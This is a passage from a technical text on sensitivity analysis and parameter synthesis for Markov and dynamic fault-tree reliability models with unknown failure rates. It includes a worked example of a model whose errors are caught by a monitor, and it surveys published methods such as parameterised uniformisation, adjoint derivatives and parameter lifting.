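For two-step failures with small rates, the relative error with k phases is 1/k, because the failure probability is proportional to the square of the deadline and the average square of an Erlang deadline is t²(1 + 1/k). If a failure takes n steps, the relative error is about n(n − 1)/(2k), so a system that goes down only after five failures in a row needs ten times as many phases as the two-rate example for the same accuracy. The approximation overestimates the failure probability when rates are small, but underestimates it near the top of the hump. With ten phases, it understates the worst case by 4 per cent.

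Adding phases enlarges the chain and raises the degree of the formula. Ten phases multiply the number of non-absorbing states by ten, so the 1,426-state chain of the textbook computer system would grow to about 14,000 states. In the two-rate example, the denominator has degree 2k for k phases, so 100 phases give a fraction of degree 200. An analyst would probably use a few phases to study the shape of the function, then check the important points with ordinary uniformisation.

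### Grids of rates

Often the analyst does not need a formula, only the set of rates for which the system meets its target. Han, Katoen and Mereacre (2008), in *Approximate parameter synthesis for probabilistic time-bounded reachability*, approximate this set with a grid over the parameter ranges, which they refine where necessary. Han describes the method in detail for two unknown parameters:

1. Lay a grid over the rectangle of possible values.
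2. Along each grid line, only one parameter varies. Solve the polynomial from uniformisation for the points where the probability equals the target.
3. Join these crossing points into polygons that enclose the acceptable values.
4. Where a cell has so many crossings that it is unclear how to join them, halve the grid spacing in that cell and its eight neighbours, and repeat.

In the two-rate example, a grid line along a would reveal the crossings at 0.24 and 9.9 that a check of the two ends misses. But if no crossing lies on the edges of a cell, the algorithm classifies the whole cell as acceptable or unacceptable, so it misses any unacceptable rates confined to the cell's interior.

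The number of grid points is another limit, since a hundred steps in each direction give about 10,000 points for two parameters and ten billion for five. Spacing also matters when the rates are poorly known. A grid from 0.01 to 10 in a hundred equal steps has only two points below 0.2, although that interval covers more than a third of the range on a logarithmic scale. Spacing the points evenly in the logarithm of the rate would suit such ranges better.

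### Bounds for a whole region

To rule out pockets of bad rates, a method has to cover every point in a region, a box with one interval for each parameter. *On Robustness Analysis of Stochastic Biochemical Systems by Probabilistic Model Checking* (2013) describes such a method, parameterised uniformisation. At each tick and for each state, it uses whichever rates in the region make the probability highest, then carries the result forward to the next tick. This gives an upper bound, and a second run that minimises the probability gives a lower bound. No fixed choice of rates can produce a more extreme result than choosing afresh every time, so the true probability lies between the two bounds for every point in the region. The running time grows as it does for ordinary uniformisation.

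The bounds are loose when the region is wide, because the program may combine rates that can't occur together. For the two-rate example with a between 0.01 and 10, the upper bound comes from setting a to 0.01 while the monitor works and to 10 once it has failed. This gives 8.6 per cent, about three times the true maximum of 2.9 per cent. The bounds are much tighter on a narrow region. With a between 1.7 and 1.9, they are 2.7 and 3.1 per cent.

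*Precise Parameter Synthesis for Stochastic Biochemical Systems* (Češka, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2014) combined these bounds with repeated splitting of the region. A journal version with the same title (Češka, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2017) guarantees answers that are precise to within any chosen tolerance. This guarantee is an improvement on grids, and the examples in the 2014 paper show how much computation it requires.

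One of them is an epidemic in a population of 100, with an unknown infection rate and an unknown recovery rate. Češka and colleagues searched for the highest probability that the infection lasts at least 100 time units and dies out before 120. As the recovery rate increases from 0.005 to 0.2, this probability rises and then falls, as in the two-rate example. Finding the peak, at about 20 per cent, took 57 subregions and 100 seconds. With both rates unknown, the search took 5,817 subregions and 3.6 hours, or 6.2 hours without a refinement that samples individual points.

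The other example is a molecular motor made of DNA. The program searched for the rates at which the motor reached the right destination often enough, and the wrong one rarely enough, within 200 minutes. It examined 47,229 subregions in 12.3 hours, even though it could leave a tenth of the parameter space undecided. Češka and colleagues report that the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of parameters. They suggest that parallel processing would help, since a program can analyze the subregions independently.

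### Trees with unresolved choices

All the methods so far assume an ordinary Markov chain. Trees that leave some choices without probabilities produce Markov automata instead. Van de Glind, Volk and Willemse describe the analysis in their June 2026 paper, *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability*, as the first for Markov automata with unknown rates and a deadline.

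The method first divides the period into short steps of length δ. A state with total outgoing rate λ is left within one step with probability 1 − e^(−λδ), and the method ignores the chance of two timed transitions in the same step. It then replaces the exponential with the first few terms of its Taylor series. Stopping at 1 − λδ underestimates the exponential and adding (λδ)²/2 overestimates it, so the two versions give an upper and a lower bound. The result is a discrete-time model with polynomial probabilities. The last step, parameter lifting, allows each state to take its own extreme parameter values. Parameterised uniformisation uses the same relaxation, and the bounds are loose on wide regions for the same reason.

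The nine models tested had between 117 and 6,912 states and one or two unknown parameters each. None is a fault tree. The closest is a manufacturing system with a limit on the probability of a failure within one time unit. Checking a region for one acceptable or unacceptable point usually took less than a second, and at most about three minutes. Dividing a whole region into acceptable and unacceptable parts was much harder. The program reached the 15-minute limit on almost every model before classifying 99.99 per cent of the region, although it often came close. For the manufacturing system, 2 per cent of the region remained undecided.

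The unresolved choices made a large difference in some models. In a streaming model, 49 per cent of the parameter region met the target however the choices were resolved, and 83 per cent met it for at least one way of resolving them. A cautious analyst of a fault tree would use the stricter requirement, since nobody controls the order in which triggered failures take effect.

The older approach is faster on ordinary chains. PRISM-PSY, a program based on parameterised uniformisation, classified 99.9 per cent of the region in 67 seconds for one model and 20 seconds for another. The new program had classified 73 and 89 per cent of the same regions after 15 minutes. But PRISM-PSY accepts only rates that are a constant times a single parameter. This excludes the rate db of an idle spare whose dormancy factor d and failure rate b are both unknown. Van de Glind and colleagues allow products of different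 parameters.

### Rates that differ by orders of magnitude

A chain is stiff if some of its rates are far larger than others. Suppose that, on average, a monitor fails once in 10,000 hours and restarts in six minutes, and the model errs once in 1,000 hours. The restart rate is 10 per hour, so uniformisation over a period of 10,000 hours needs about 100,000 ticks, nearly all of which leave the state unchanged. For a chain of a few thousand states, this would take perhaps a second for one set of rates, but many hours for tens of thousands of subregions.

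Short time steps scale far worse. The error bound that van de Glind and colleagues use is roughly λ²tδ/2, where λ is the largest total rate out of any state, so the number of steps needed for an error of ε is about (λt)²/(2ε). Their timings fit this. On one model, raising the unknown rate from between 1 and 2 to between 19 and 20 increased the time for a check from 0.12 to 12.5 seconds, and reducing the allowed error to a tenth multiplied the time by about ten again. In the monitor example, an error of one in a thousand would require five trillion steps.

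Rare failures add to the difficulty, because the error has to be small compared with the probability limit. The limits in the nine tests lie between 0.01 and 0.8. For a limit of one in a million, the number of short steps would grow by a factor of at least 10,000. Uniformisation would need only a few more ticks, because the Poisson probabilities fall off very quickly.

Wide parameter ranges cause a similar problem even without repair, because q has to cover the top of every range. If a could be anywhere between 0.01 and 1,000, uniformisation would use over 1,000 ticks for the whole region, including the part where the model hardly ever errs. Splitting the region first lets each part have its own q. In the published tests described here, the widest range for a rate is only a factor of 60, for the infection rate in the epidemic.

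Stiffness does not slow the calculation with an Erlang deadline, because state elimination takes the same number of operations whatever the size of the rates. An analyst can also remove the fast part of the chain by hand. In the monitor example, the monitor fails and restarts so quickly compared with the model's errors that only its long-run share of time out of service matters. The probability of harm is then close to (m/(m + r))(1 − e^(−at)), or about one in 100,000, with a relative error of about one part in 10,000.

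## Derivatives: how much each rate matters near one value

An analyst who already has a best estimate for each rate may only need to know how much a small error in an estimate would change the result. The partial derivative of a measure with respect to a rate gives this. It is the slope of the solution function, which maps rates to the measure, when only that rate changes. In the two-rate example, the eventual probability of harm is m/(a + m). Its derivative is a/(a + m)² with respect to m and −m/(a + m)² with respect to a. At a = 1 and m = 0.1, these are about 0.83 and −0.083.

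The derivative for the monitor's rate m is ten times the size of the one for the model's rate a only because m is smaller. Adding 0.01 raises m by a tenth and a by a hundredth. The elasticity corrects for this by measuring the percentage change in the result for a one per cent change in a rate. It equals the derivative times the rate, divided by the result. Here it is 0.91 for m and −0.91 for a, so the same small percentage error in either rate changes the result by about the same amount, in opposite directions.

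The two elasticities cancel because multiplying every rate by the same factor changes how soon events happen but not which is likely to happen first. For the same reason, the elasticities of all the rates in a chain add up to zero for any eventual failure probability and to −1 for any MTTF, so an analyst can check a program's output by adding them up. For the repaired monitor, whose formula is m/(a + m + r), the elasticities at r = 10 are 0.99 for m, −0.90 for r and −0.09 for a.

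### Without a formula

When the formula is too long to derive, the analyst can differentiate the linear equations behind it. For the repaired monitor, these were (a + m)h = mg and (a + r)g = a + rh, where h is the probability of harm from "all working" and g the probability from "monitor failed". Differentiating both with respect to m gives

(a + m)h′ − mg′ = g − h and (a + r)g′ − rh′ = 0.

The unknowns are now the derivatives h′ and g′, with the same coefficients as before. Solving the original equations with a = 1, m = 0.1 and r = 10 gives h = 0.0090 and g = 0.0991, and solving the new ones gives h′ = 0.0893. *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains* (Badings, Junges and colleagues, 2023) computes derivatives this way for discrete-time chains, solving one system of equations for the result and another for each parameter.

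The adjoint method needs only one additional solve, however many rates there are. It rests on a simple rule: the derivative for a transition's rate is the expected total time the chain spends in the state it leaves, multiplied by the change in the probability of harm when the transition happens. The expected times come from a second system of equations, with the rows and columns of the coefficients swapped. For the repaired monitor, they are 0.991 periods in "all working" and 0.0090 in "monitor failed". All three derivatives then follow by multiplication:

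- For m, 0.991 × (0.0991 − 0.0090) = 0.0893.
- For r, 0.0090 × (0.0090 − 0.0991) = −0.00081.
- For a, which labels two transitions, 0.991 × (0 − 0.0090) + 0.0090 × (1 − 0.0991) = −0.00081.

The elasticity of a is so small because, as the last line shows, errors that the monitor catches lower the eventual probability of harm by about as much as errors that it misses raise it. The same rule holds for the MTTF, with the expected remaining time in place of the probability of harm.

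### With a deadline

Solving differential equations for the probability of each state over time gives the unreliability at time t. Balan (2005), in *Adjoint Sensitivity Analysis Procedure of Markov Chains*, describes two ways to compute its derivatives with respect to the rates. The forward method adds one system of differential equations for each rate. The adjoint method uses two runs, regardless of the number of rates. One run goes forward and gives the probability of being in each state at each moment u. The other goes backward from t and gives the probability, from each state at u, that the system fails by t. The derivative with respect to a transition's rate is the integral over u of the probability of being in the state the transition leaves, multiplied by the change in failure probability that the transition causes.

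Each additional measure takes another backward run, so Balan recommends the forward method when there are more measures than rates. Reliability studies nearly always have more rates than measures. Balan's program converted a fault tree into a Markov chain and applied the adjoint method to the accelerator of a planned test facility for fusion materials, over a mission of 168 hours. The adjoint method took less computing time than the older methods, and its results agreed well with theirs.

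The analyst can also differentiate the uniformisation series term by term, which Balan credits to Heidelberger and Goyal. This method slows down on stiff chains, as the original series does. For chains without loops, *Transient analysis of acyclic markov chains* (Maire, Reibman and Trivedi, 1987) describes a program that derives the solution as a formula in t and also computes its derivatives.

In the two-rate example with a = 1 and m = 0.1, the probability of harm by t = 1 has an elasticity of 0.97 with respect to m and 0.40 with respect to a. The probability that harm ever occurs has an elasticity of −0.91 with respect to a. A slightly more error-prone model is therefore more likely to cause harm in the first period but less likely to ever cause it, so the analyst has to choose a measure before asking whether a rate raises or lowers it.

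Haverkort and Meeuwissen (1995), in *Sensitivity & Uncertainty Analysis of Markov-Reward Models*, found a similar reversal in a flight-control computer with redundant processors and data busses. They differentiated two measures with respect to bus coverage, the share of bus failures that the computer contains. Higher coverage made the computer more dependable but lowered its average performance. After a contained failure, the computer keeps running with one bus fewer, while an uncontained failure shuts it down until a manual repair restores everything. With the repair times in the model, shutting down for the full repair gave better average performance than continuing with one bus fewer.

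### Birnbaum and criticality importance

Reliability engineers ranked components by derivatives long before anyone applied derivatives to DFTs. In 1969, Birnbaum defined a component's importance as the derivative of the system's reliability with respect to the component's reliability. *Birnbaum Importance*, a page of a PTC software manual, defines it equivalently for static trees as the probability of the top event if the component has failed, minus the probability if it has not. For an OR gate whose two inputs fail with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, the importance is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the first input and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for the second.

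Criticality importance is Birnbaum's measure multiplied by the component's failure probability and divided by the system's. In a static tree, this is the elasticity of the system's failure probability with respect to the component's. For the OR gate, criticality importance is 0.29 for the first input and 0.64 for the second. The second input is more than twice as critical, mainly because it is twice as likely to fail.

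The two definitions of Birnbaum importance agree because the failure probability of a static tree is a linear function of each component's failure probability. The derivative of the tree's failure probability with respect to a component's failure rate λ is the component's Birnbaum importance times te^(−λt), the derivative of the component's failure probability 1 − e^(−λt).

The definitions give different results when the order of failures matters, because the outcome then depends on when each component fails as well as on whether it has failed by time t. In the two-rate example with a = 10, m = 0.1 and t = 1, the probability of harm is 0.99 per cent if the model has erred by the deadline and zero if it has not. The difference between these probabilities gives the model's errors a small positive importance, but the derivative is negative because slightly more frequent errors would make harm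 less likely.

Criticality importance is even less informative here. Harm requires both events, so its probability is zero if either has not happened, and the measure equals exactly 1 for both the monitor and the model, whatever their rates. This value correctly implies that a model that never errs would cause no harm, but an engineer who can only make errors a little rarer needs the elasticity, which for the rate a can be anywhere between about −1 and +1.

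Static trees have a version of this problem too when the system is noncoherent, meaning that a component's failure can sometimes help it. Andrews and Beeson extended Birnbaum's measure to such systems because existing importance measures assumed that failures never help. *Calculation of the System Unavailability Measures of Component Importance* by Andrews and Lunt extends Birnbaum and criticality importance to fault trees whose events depend on one another. In *Importance analysis with Markov chains*, Fricks and Trivedi (2003) compute importance for general Markov chains by assigning a reward to each state, so they need no logical formula. None of these definitions has become standard for dynamic systems, and *Sensitivity and importance analysis of Markov models using perturbation analysis* describes the problem as "widely open".

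### From whole trees to modules

Dugan and Ou brought sensitivity analysis to DFTs in a 2000 conference paper. Their later paper, *Approximate sensitivity analysis for acyclic Markov reliability models* (2003), gives an approximation that needs only the solution of the original chain. According to Balan, the program groups the states as it builds the chain, by whether the system has failed and whether the component of interest has failed. The estimate is then calculated from the probabilities of these groups, with separate rules for spares. Dugan and Ou report that the approximation performs quite well in their test cases.

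The obvious estimate from such groups is the difference between the two conditional probabilities above, divided where needed by the probabilities of the component's two conditions. For the monitor at a = 1, this estimate is 0.269, close to the exact derivative of 0.275 with respect to the monitor's failure probability. For the model at a = 10, the estimate has the wrong sign. An analyst should therefore check such estimates against an exact derivative for any component that feeds the right-hand side of a priority-AND gate.

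Modules help with a separate problem, the size of the chain. A module is a subtree that shares no components with the rest of the tree. Three independent modules with 100 states each could require a joint chain of a million states, but solving them separately involves only 300. If the gates above a module are static, the chain rule gives the derivative of the system's failure probability with respect to the rate of a component inside the module. It is the derivative of the system's failure probability with respect to the module's, times the derivative of the module's failure probability with respect to that rate.

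For example, suppose the system fails if the two-rate example ends in harm or if a power supply with a failure rate of 0.01 fails. At t = 1, the first factor is the probability that the power supply still works, 0.990. The second is the two-rate example's derivative with respect to m, 0.249. Their product, 0.246, is the derivative for the whole system, which we can calculate without building the system's chain.

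Older programs replaced a solved module with a single event. Kabir, Aslansefat and colleagues (2020) note in *A Hybrid Modular Approach for Dynamic Fault Tree Analysis* that this made the components inside difficult to include in a sensitivity analysis. Lo, Huang and colleagues (2005), in *Reliability and Sensitivity Analysis of Embedded Systems with Modular Dynamic Fault Trees*, also split dynamic modules into independent subtrees, accepting a small loss of accuracy in the sensitivities. Kabir and colleagues added a modified Birnbaum measure and used simulation for lifetimes that are not exponential.

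Splitting a module below a dynamic gate is risky because the gate's output depends on when its inputs fail. Kabir and colleagues convert the failure probability of a static subtree into a single constant rate before passing it to the gate. For example, an AND gate over two components that each fail at rate 1 has failed by t = 1 with probability 0.40, which corresponds to a constant rate of 0.51. That rate gives a failure probability of 0.23 by t = 0.5, but the true value is 0.15. If this subtree were the left input of a priority-AND gate, the error would make the harmful order look too likely.

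Most recently, Sher, Stoelinga and Volk (2024) return to the modular calculation of criticality values in *Modular Criticality Analysis for Dynamic Fault Trees*. They analyse each independent subtree separately and report that this limits the growth in the number of states in their experiments. The gain depends on the tree having independent parts, and a power supply that triggers failures everywhere would join most of a tree into one module.

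Computing importance is already fast for the static part of a tree. *BDDs Strike Back* (2022) compares how quickly Storm and XFTA, another fault tree program, compute the Birnbaum importance of every basic event. XFTA was faster for a single time point, but Storm was orders of magnitude faster for 1,000 time points. Storm also keeps the Markov chains of dynamic modules in memory, so it can run several queries without rebuilding the chains.

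### Which parameter to test next

A parameter with a large derivative may not be worth testing if the analyst already knows its value well. Badings and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery vehicle that crosses five types of terrain and sometimes slips. From a limited number of trials on each terrain, they estimated that a delivery would take 25.5 steps on average. The true value was 21.6.

The slipping probability on the fourth terrain had the largest derivative, 23.0, compared with 16.0 for the first. But the fourth terrain already had 60 trials, while the first had 12. Badings and colleagues therefore replaced each probability with an interval that narrows as trials accumulate, and differentiated the upper bound on the number of steps with respect to the number of trials. One more trial on the first terrain lowered the bound by about 2.74 steps, compared with 0.07 for one more on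 the fourth.

A chain with a set of possible probabilities in each state, such as these intervals, is called a robust Markov chain. Computing derivatives for it takes three steps:

1. Find the worst-case result by solving a linear program, which optimises a linear expression under linear constraints.
2. Identify the constraints that hold exactly at the solution. They show which ends of the intervals the worst case uses.
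3. Treat these constraints as equations and differentiate them, as for an ordinary chain.

The method fails where the worst case switches from one end of an interval to the other, because the result can have a kink there and so no single slope. The failure is detectable because the equations in step 3 have no unique solution at such a point.

When a model has thousands of parameters, Badings and colleagues look for only the k highest derivatives. A second linear program gives each parameter a weight between 0 and 1, requires the weights to add up to k, and maximises the weighted sum of the derivatives. The sum is largest when the k highest derivatives each have weight 1. Finding strongly negative derivatives requires a separate run that minimises the sum.

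For an ordinary chain with 1.28 million states and 1,000 parameters, computing the result took 15 minutes and finding the ten highest derivatives took 27 minutes. Badings and colleagues estimate that computing all 1,000 derivatives one by one would take over ten hours. Robust chains were much harder to solve. With 20,000 states and 1,000 parameters, computing the worst-case result took almost six minutes, and finding the ten highest derivatives then took only four seconds. With 80,000 states, the program could not compute the worst-case result within an hour.

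These comparisons probably overstate the benefit of the second linear program. One adjoint solve would give all 1,000 derivatives of the ordinary chain, most likely in about the time of the original solve. Sorting them would identify the ten highest.

The derivatives did help choose tests. Badings and colleagues repeatedly chose one parameter to sample further in two models, one with 100 terrain types and one of a drone with 1,053 parameters. Choosing the parameter with the best derivative moved the bound towards the true result faster than sampling evenly, picking the widest interval, or weighting the intervals by how often the vehicle would visit each state.

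Badings and colleagues work with expected totals in discrete time, without a deadline. An analyst could add a deadline through the Erlang approximation, but this makes the chain larger. The worst case can also use a different value from the interval in each state, even when the states share a component, so the bound can be loose for the same reason as in parameterised uniformisation.

### Where the sign changes

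All these derivatives describe the solution function at one point. The table gives the elasticities of the probability of harm by t = 1 in the two-rate example, with m = 0.1. The last two columns split the elasticity for a between its two transitions.

| a | Elasticity for m | Elasticity for a | From errors the monitor misses | From errors the monitor catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
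| 1 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.69 | −0.30 |
| 1.8 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.50 | −0.49 |
| 10 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0.00 | −0.99 |

Extrapolating in a straight line from the derivative at a = 0.01 to a = 10 gives a 48 per cent probability of harm, but the true figure is 0.99 per cent. An analyst who uses the derivative at a = 1.8 will conclude that the error rate hardly matters and rank it last for testing, although the probability of harm is 60 times lower at a = 0.01. Ranking rates by their effect over the full range avoids this mistake.

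Derivatives can be reliable even when the range of rates is wide. Haverkort and Meeuwissen studied a repairable unit with a standby, in which each of the two failure rates could range from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹. A straight-line approximation put the average loss of performance at 1.44 per cent. Sampling gave 1.52 per cent if the two rates varied independently and 1.61 per cent if they rose and fell together. The approximation was close because repair was much faster than failure, which made the result almost linear in the failure rates.

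The adjoint rule can help determine in advance whether a derivative's sign can change. If every transition labeled by a rate leads to a state at least as dangerous as the one it leaves, for all values in the region and however much time remains, the derivative with respect to that rate can't be negative anywhere in the region. The condition holds for m, because losing the monitor never makes harm less likely, but not for a, which labels one transition to harm and another to safety.

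## Finding the rates that meet a target

When the evidence only places each rate somewhere in an interval, a safety target has to hold across a whole region of rates. An analyst can set a program three tasks for such a region:

- **Feasibility.** Does at least one combination of rates in the region meet the target?
- **Verification.** Do all combinations in the region meet it?
- **Partitioning.** Which parts of the region meet it? The program divides the region into safe, unsafe and undecided boxes, and stops when the safe and unsafe boxes cover a chosen share of the region, often 95 per cent.

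Feasibility is useful for rates that somebody can choose, such as how quickly engineers repair a monitor. Rates that are fixed but unknown need verification, because finding one combination in the region that meets the target does not show that the true combination meets it. If verification fails, partitioning helps by showing which rates miss the target. It rarely classifies the full region, because the boundary between safe and unsafe rates is usually curved and no finite number of boxes fits a curve exactly.

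All three tasks are hard in general. According to Jansen and colleagues, feasibility is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in several unknowns has a real root, even for chains without loops whose only symbolic labels are x and 1 − x. This makes feasibility complete for the existential theory of the reals and at least as hard as NP-complete problems, so there is probably no program that solves every case quickly. Verification is no easier, because it amounts to showing that missing the target is infeasible. But if the number of parameters is fixed, the time needed to decide feasibility grows only polynomially with the size of the chain. An analyst therefore gains more from reducing the number of unknown rates than from shrinking the tree.

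In practice, finding some rates that meet the target is much easier than proving that all rates in a region do. A single run with numerical rates can confirm that a guess meets the target, and a single bad combination refutes a claim that the region is safe. Jansen and colleagues report that sampling programs cope with millions of states but only about ten parameters, while methods that improve a guess step by step can handle thousands of parameters. Neither kind of search can prove that a region is safe. It makes sense to look for a counterexample first and attempt a proof only if the search finds none.

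### Solving the formula exactly

For the repaired monitor, the eventual probability of harm is m/(a + m + r). It exceeds 1 per cent only when 99m > a + r. Suppose a lies between 0.5 and 2, m between 0.05 and 0.2, and r between 20 and 40. The left side is then at most 19.8 and the right side at least 20.5, so the probability stays below 1 per cent throughout the region.

The same inequality can be used to choose r when engineers don't know a and m. They have to plan for m = 0.2 and a = 0.5, which requires r to be at least 19.3. With a period of 1,000 hours, they must restore a failed monitor within about 52 hours on average.

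Longer formulas need an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities or proves that there are none. The analyst gives it the formula, the limits of the region and the negation of the target. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the region is safe. Any solution it finds is a counterexample that the analyst can check with an ordinary run.

The analyst can also skip the formula and give the solver the linear equations behind it, along with the negation of the target. This avoids state elimination but adds one unknown per state, which makes the problem harder to solve.

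Exact solving has no approximation error, but Jansen and colleagues found that it does not scale beyond a few parameters. It can be the better choice for models within that limit. They describe a test on a model with 33 states and one parameter, which represents a protocol that returns a network of five processes to a correct state. The exact solver classified at least 99 per cent of the parameter space in 15 seconds. Parameter lifting, the main alternative, classified 64 per cent within milliseconds but only 2 per cent more in the rest of an hour-long run.

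### Parameter lifting

Parameter lifting, which Quatmann, Dehnert and colleagues introduced in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models: Faster Than Ever* (2016), needs neither the formula nor a solver. It works as follows:

1. **Drop the dependence between states.** Each state gets its own copy of every parameter. The relaxed model still includes all the original chains, namely those in which the copies agree, so its highest failure probability is never below the true maximum.
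2. **Keep only the ends of each interval.** A copy affects the transitions out of just one state. With everything else fixed, the failure probability is one linear function of that copy divided by another. Such a fraction either only rises or only falls over an interval, so its extremes lie at the ends.
3. **Bound the relaxed model.** Each state now offers a choice between combinations of interval ends. This makes the model a Markov decision process, and standard programs can compute the highest and lowest probability that any set of choices produces.
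4. **Compare the bounds with the target.** If even the highest probability meets the target, the region is safe. If even the lowest misses it, the region is unsafe. Otherwise the program splits the region and repeats the calculation on each part, where the copies have less room to disagree.

*Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which a chain reaches a certain end state only by taking three steps, with probabilities p, 1 − p and q. Here p lies between 0.3 and 0.6, q lies between 0.6 and 0.7, and the probability of reaching the end state has to stay below 20 per cent.

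The true probability, p(1 − p)q, is at most 17.5 per cent, at p = 0.5 and q = 0.7, so the region is safe. But the relaxed model can use p = 0.6 in one step and p = 0.3 in the other, which gives 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 29.4 per cent. No single value of p produces this result, so the program has to split the region.

| Range of p | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 29.4% | Undecided |
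| 0.3 to 0.4 | 19.6% | Safe |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 25.2% | Undecided |
| 0.4 to 0.47 | 19.7% | Safe |
| 0.47 to 0.53 | 19.7% | Safe |
| 0.53 to 0.6 | 19.7% | Safe |

The first three rows come from Heck and colleagues, who note that the proof then needs at least three more boxes, or six checks in total. The cuts at 0.47 and 0.53 reach this minimum. A program that kept halving the range from 0.4 to 0.6 would need nine.

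The number of parameters limits lifting far more than the number of states. In the tests by Quatmann and colleagues, the program classified 95 per cent of the parameter space for a model with 45 million states and two parameters in 49 minutes, using 119 boxes. A model with 1,304 states and four parameters took 27 minutes and required 1.25 million boxes. Jansen and colleagues put the practical limit at about 15 parameters, unless the dependence between states has little effect on the result.

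### Merging steps before lifting

Heck and colleagues reduce splitting by first applying their big-step transformation, which merges steps in the chain that depend on the same parameter. In the example, the steps with probabilities p and 1 − p become one step with probability p(1 − p), which lies between 0.21 and 0.25 throughout the region. Multiplying 0.25 by the highest value of q gives the true maximum, 17.5 per cent, so one check is enough instead of six.

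This merging is a partial form of state elimination. Complete elimination would always give an exact bound, but the formula could become exponentially long, so the transformation merges only loop-free parts of the chain that depend on a single parameter.

The original form of lifting can't handle the merged step, because p(1 − p) rises and then falls. Its values at the two ends of p's range are 0.21 and 0.24, so checking only the ends would miss the highest value. The generalised method computes the full range of each transition probability. The result is an interval Markov chain, in which every transition has an interval of possible probabilities. The probabilities of the transitions out of a state can take any values in their intervals that add up to one, regardless of the values at other states.

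To test the method, Heck and colleagues searched each region for its most extreme probability, then used the program to prove that no parameter values went more than 0.00001 beyond it. The transformation never increased the number of boxes. With it, the program finished one model with 100 parameters within two seconds and without any splitting, whereas without it, the program reached the one-hour limit on a version of that model with only five parameters. On a model of an unreliable circuit, the transformation made some proofs much faster but others slower, because the transformation itself took so long.

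Without the transformation, the generalised method took 1.46 times as long as the original on average, but it handled states with many parameters much better. In a model whose first state had n possible successors, the original method needed 2ⁿ⁻¹ options in that state. The original took 126 seconds for n = 23 and ran out of memory at n = 24, while the generalised method took less than a second for every n up to 32.

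This last result matters for fault trees, although Heck and colleagues tested none. Any component may fail first, so the initial state has a transition for almost every component. With 20 separate failure rates, the original method would have about a million options in that state alone.

The generalised method also accepts intervals that include zero. In the two-rate example with a between 0 and 1, the eventual probability of harm is 0 at a = 0 but close to 1 just above it. The method would return bounds of 0 and 1, which are correct but uninformative. The formula m/(a + m) is wrong at a = 0, where it gives 1 instead of 0.

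In another test, Heck and colleagues checked 65,536 designs of a power-management controller at once, each with the same two unknown probabilities. This took 0.62 seconds, compared with 699 seconds for checking them one by one. An engineer could probably use the same approach to compare versions of a system with and without certain spares.

### Using rates instead of probabilities

Lifting works on transition probabilities, so an analyst with unknown failure rates must first convert the rates to probabilities. Dividing each rate by the total rate out of its state gives fractions such as m/(a + m), but the original method accepts only polynomials in which no parameter is squared.

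Uniformisation avoids these fractions, because the probability of a transition at each tick is its rate divided by a fixed number q. The ticks that leave the chain in place don't change where it ends up. They also make the MTTF simple to compute, because every tick adds the same average time, 1/q. Products such as db, the rate of an idle spare, are allowed because each parameter appears only to the first power. However, a stiff chain needs a great many ticks.

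Lifting often gives loose bounds for fault trees because a component's rate appears in every state where the component still works. For example, suppose a lies between 0.5 and 2, m between 0.05 and 0.2, and r between 5 and 20. The true maximum of m/(a + m + r) is 3.5 per cent. In the relaxed model, a can be 0.5 while the monitor works, which gives the monitor more time to fail. It can then be 2 once the monitor has failed, which makes an error before the repair more likely. This raises the bound to 10.3 per cent.

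If the target is 5 per cent, the program therefore has to split the region. Dividing the range of a at 0.71, 1 and 1.41 is enough, because the four resulting boxes have bounds of 4.7, 4.5, 4.2 and 3.9 per cent. Without repair, lifting gives the exact maximum without any splitting. Once the monitor has failed permanently, the next error causes harm whatever the value of a, so it doesn't matter that the copies of a take different values.

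### When the corners are enough

The repaired monitor doesn't need lifting. Its eventual probability of harm rises with m and falls with a and r throughout the region, so it is highest at m = 0.2, a = 0.5 and r = 5. One ordinary run at this corner gives 3.5 per cent, which proves that the whole region meets the 5 per cent target.

The result is monotonic in a rate if it only rises or only falls as that rate increases. If the analyst knows whether the result rises or falls with each rate, two corners give its exact range, however many rates there are. If the result is monotonic in each rate but the direction depends on the other rates, the extremes still lie at corners, but the analyst may have to check all of them. With ten rates there are 1,024 corners to check, which is feasible for a small chain.

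Analysts can check for monotonicity in two main ways. If they have a formula, they can use a solver to search for a point where the derivative has the wrong sign. Otherwise, they can use the adjoint rule from the previous section to check whether a rate's transitions all lead towards danger or all lead away from it.

This test can miss monotonic cases. The rate a of the repaired monitor fails it in both directions because one of its transitions leads to harm and the other to safety, but the formula shows that the probability always falls as a increases. Heck and colleagues cite work by Spel, Junges and Katoen that uses monotonicity to avoid useless splits during lifting.

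Partial monotonicity also saves work. In the two-rate example with a deadline, only a produces a hump, so the analyst can fix m at the top of its range and split only the range of a.

### Partitioning the rates of a fault tree

Volk and colleagues applied partitioning to the motorbike with one spare wheel. One mounted wheel fails at rate 1, and the rates of the other mounted wheel (x) and the spare (y) are unknown. The target is an MTTF above 1.5. Their program derives a formula for the MTTF, then uses an SMT solver to find boxes of x and y values where the MTTF is certainly above 1.5 (safe) or certainly below it (unsafe). A strip along the boundary between the safe and unsafe boxes remains undecided.

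In this example, the MTTF falls as either rate rises, because every wheel failure shortens the motorbike's expected remaining life. The method does not require this monotonicity, but it makes the analysis easier. To prove that every point in a box meets the target, the analyst only has to check the corner where both rates are highest. With a dormancy factor of 0.1, for instance, the MTTF at x = y = 0.5 is 1.53, so every combination with both rates at or below 0.5 meets the target. At x = y = 0.6 it is 1.35, so every combination with both rates at or above 0.6 misses it.

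For HECS, the textbook computer system, the program classified 90 per cent of the parameter space within four minutes. Computing the formula took five seconds, so most of the time went into solving inequalities with it.

Volk and colleagues also give a small tree whose MTTF is not monotonic in the one unknown rate. The two-rate example behaves the same way if a power supply that fails at rate c can also bring down the system. The system is now certain to fail eventually, so the MTTF exists, and it equals

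MTTF = (1 + a/c + m/(a + c)) / (a + m + c).

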